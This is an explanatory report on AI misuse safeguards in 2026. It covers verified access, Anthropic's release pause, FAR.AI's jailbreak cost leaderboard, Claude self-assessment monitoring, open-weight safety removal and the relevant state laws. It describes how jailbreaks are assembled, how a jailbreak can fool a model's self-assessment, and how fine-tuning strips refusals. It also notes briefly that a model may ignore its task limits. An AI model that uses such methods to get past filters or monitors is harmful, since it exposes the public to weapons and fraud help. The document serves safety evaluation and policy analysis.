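Some simple arithmetic shows why verification can justify a different answer to the same request. Let p be the chance that the person asking is malicious, B the benefit of helping an honest user and H the harm of helping a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm if

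(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B/(B + H).

If helping a criminal does 500 times as much harm as helping a legitimate user does good, the developer should answer only when the probability that the requester is a criminal is below about 0.2%. If one in 100 members of the public who ask for a certain exploit is a criminal, but only one in 10,000 verified professionals who ask is, the developer should refuse the public and help the professionals. A better classifier could not distinguish the two groups if both type the same words.

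The robustness of the public filters affects how much access the public gets. The less well they withstand attacks, the wider the safety margin has to be, and if no margin is wide enough, the developer has to withhold the model from the public.

However, verification creates new targets, because an attacker who steals a verified account or gets a job at a verified company faces weaker filters than an ordinary customer does. A prompt injection could also exploit a verified organisation's agent without the organisation knowing. Verification does nothing about misalignment, because the two models have the same weights. If Mythos 5.2 tends to ignore the limits of its task, Fable 5.2 probably does too, though its extra filters may catch some cases.

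### The November 2026 pause

Three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Claude Fable 5 had resisted every attack in an independent comparison that July, so the company evidently wants its filters to do more than resist common attacks.

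Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, for different reasons. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wants time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei is ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

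A company worried about misuse can finish a model and hold back its release, because better filters can make an existing model safe enough to sell. If the company is worried about what the model itself might do, it has more reason to wait before creating it, since its own staff would be among the first people exposed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for such restraint on the grounds that responsible practices spread. Recruits and customers favour the company that adopts a practice, and competitors then copy it. Amodei admits a tension, since this works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

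In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to an earlier version of this argument in September. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A voluntary pause gives some support to both positions. Anthropic gave up revenue by pausing, which is evidence of sincerity. But it can end the pause whenever it decides that its filters are good enough, and since its stock market debut on 19 November it has had shareholders who may want it to do so soon.

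### What it cost to break four models

A developer can't tell whether a new filter is good just by checking that it improves on the previous one. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' models with the same attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

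The team tried the attacks on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and radiological or nuclear harm. Tests on a few requests eliminated most attacks, and the team ran larger tests on the rest. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
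|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost depends mainly on how many attacks an attacker must try before one works. In tests, 63 of 1,000 attacks worked on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average, compared with about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When none of 1,000 attacks works, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, which means an attacker would need more than 330 tries on average. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate one another. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, and the real cost could be far higher.

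For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The $58 figure therefore applies to an attacker who has the toolkit but doesn't know which building blocks usually work. Someone with that knowledge would probably succeed on one of the first few tries.

The test may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and it missed 23.6% of real successes when compared with human graders. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would then have a measured success rate of about 69%, too low to count as universal. False positives were rare, at 2.3%, so the totals in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

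A more serious limit is that every attack was fixed in advance. The researchers left out methods that learn from a model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. These methods work best against strong defences, and government testers had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. The comparison is good evidence that two of the models were easy to break in July, but much weaker evidence of how hard the other two are for a determined specialist to break.

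FAR.AI proposed the test as a minimum standard. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of these common techniques can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though passing does not certify that the model is secure. The researchers chose attacks that some developers already defend against in their public products, so a company whose model fails cannot claim that the problem is unsolved. They recommend defences including independent filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors on the model's reasoning and activations.

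*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends on the least secure frontier model an attacker can access, because an attacker blocked by one model will try another. This limits what a single careful company can achieve. If Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 could give the same help, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would barely hinder an attacker willing to spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead. Strong safeguards matter most on the model with the most dangerous abilities, because an attacker blocked there has to settle for a less capable one.

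Safeguards don't always improve with each version. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Developers can't assume that earlier test results still hold after an update.

### What use reveals

Some kinds of misuse are discovered only after release because nobody thought to test for them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation after answering. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment with Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority, both at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so misuse that both systems missed would not lower them.

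Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account, describes one business customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, investigators used the method to find a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Anthropic has also improved its other classifiers by training them on the misuse they missed.

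Self-assessment can find unexpected violations, apparently because Claude can draw on its general understanding of what a user is trying to do, whereas an ordinary classifier looks for what its training data marked as harmful. In one experiment, researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks, or all examples of financial fraud, from the data that taught Claude to make these assessments, and it still flagged those categories almost as well as before. The ability grew with model size. Of the four sizes tested, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

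O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model's report about itself. A jailbreak that led Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, whereas a small external filter is at least isolated from the deception. The press account supports this worry. When the researchers used self-assessment to block answers immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so roughly two thirds of the previously successful attacks still worked.

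Blocking shows attackers which message caused a refusal, so they can change it and try again. This is partly why Anthropic runs the assessments silently. It groups the flags by customer every night so that reviewers can start with accounts that have many serious ones. Large customers will accumulate false flags just because they have so many conversations, so reviewers have to consider the rate and severity of flags as well as the number.

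Silent monitoring detects a violation only after the user has received the answer. Closing an account after a day prevents most of the harm from a scam that takes weeks of messages to thousands of victims, but a single answer may be enough to tell someone how to make a weapon. Finding that answer the same night might help the police, but it would do little else. Monitoring after the fact is therefore a poor substitute for blocking in areas where a single failure could be catastrophic. Even for slower harms, finding 100,000 violations from one customer means that the earlier safeguards let a very large number of them through.

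Flagging conversations also reduces users' privacy. The headline of the Chinese account is a complaint that every chat has to pass a secret review, and users do not see the extra instruction or Claude's verdict. Automatic filters already examined conversations, so a verdict that no person reads adds a fairly small intrusion. The intrusion is larger when an employee opens a flagged conversation. Many of the conversations flagged by mistake will be about subjects such as abuse, drugs or crime, which people may have raised because they needed help. If employees read only the highest-priority flags, they would see fewer of these conversations but miss more of the misuse that looks minor at first.

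The child abuse case strongly supports some monitoring of this kind, since no other safeguard had caught it, but it gives less support for keeping all the flags for a long time or using them for other purposes. Independent checks on who reads flagged conversations, and how often those conversations turn out to be harmless, would let outsiders judge whether the benefit is worth the intrusion.

### Models that anyone can download

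None of this protects an open-weight model once people run it on their own computers. They can leave out the filters, and the developer can't see their conversations or attacks. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. This has become ordinary enough that, for FAR.AI's own comparison, the researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests. They chose open models to rate them because commercial models often refused.

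The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once, but *Security Stress Test* notes that nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people already have, so a jailbreak that works on them will work indefinitely. A company can't reverse the release of a model's weights, and any safeguard has to be in the weights from the start.

One way to build a safeguard into a model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help with biological weapons, then a classifier to decide which of these to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full data, and compared them on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

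The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did just as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then trained the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. A few dozen steps of such training often undo safety training applied to a finished model. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best existing defences withstood. This makes sense because restoring a habit of answering should take less data than teaching a missing subject.

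The protection has a large gap, though, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker with a search tool or the right textbook could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. Larger models may also work out some of it from general biology, though a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to test this. The method suits subjects where the dangerous facts are specialised. Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from a model meant to write secure software would be much harder, since finding a flaw takes the same understanding as fixing it. Filtering also cannot help with models that are already public.

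Open weights benefit research. Most academic experiments on probes, autoencoders and circuit breakers used open models, because white-box access to commercial ones is rare. But somebody will remove the safeguards from an open model, so its developer has to weigh these benefits against the harm the model could do with no safeguards, which is a stricter test than a hosted model has to pass.

### What the law requires

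Two American states have passed laws that require large developers to explain their decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

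Publishing a framework lets others cite a company's commitments when questioning its conduct, and compulsory reports should make failures harder to hide. But a framework describes what a company intends to do and does not prove that its safeguards work. Anthropic had a public framework throughout the eleven months when its biological weapons filter was not running on contractors' conversations.

Amodei's proposals would go further than either law. They include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Under the proposals, governments could also block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would need testers to have enough time. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to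 study a new model before its release, down from weeks.
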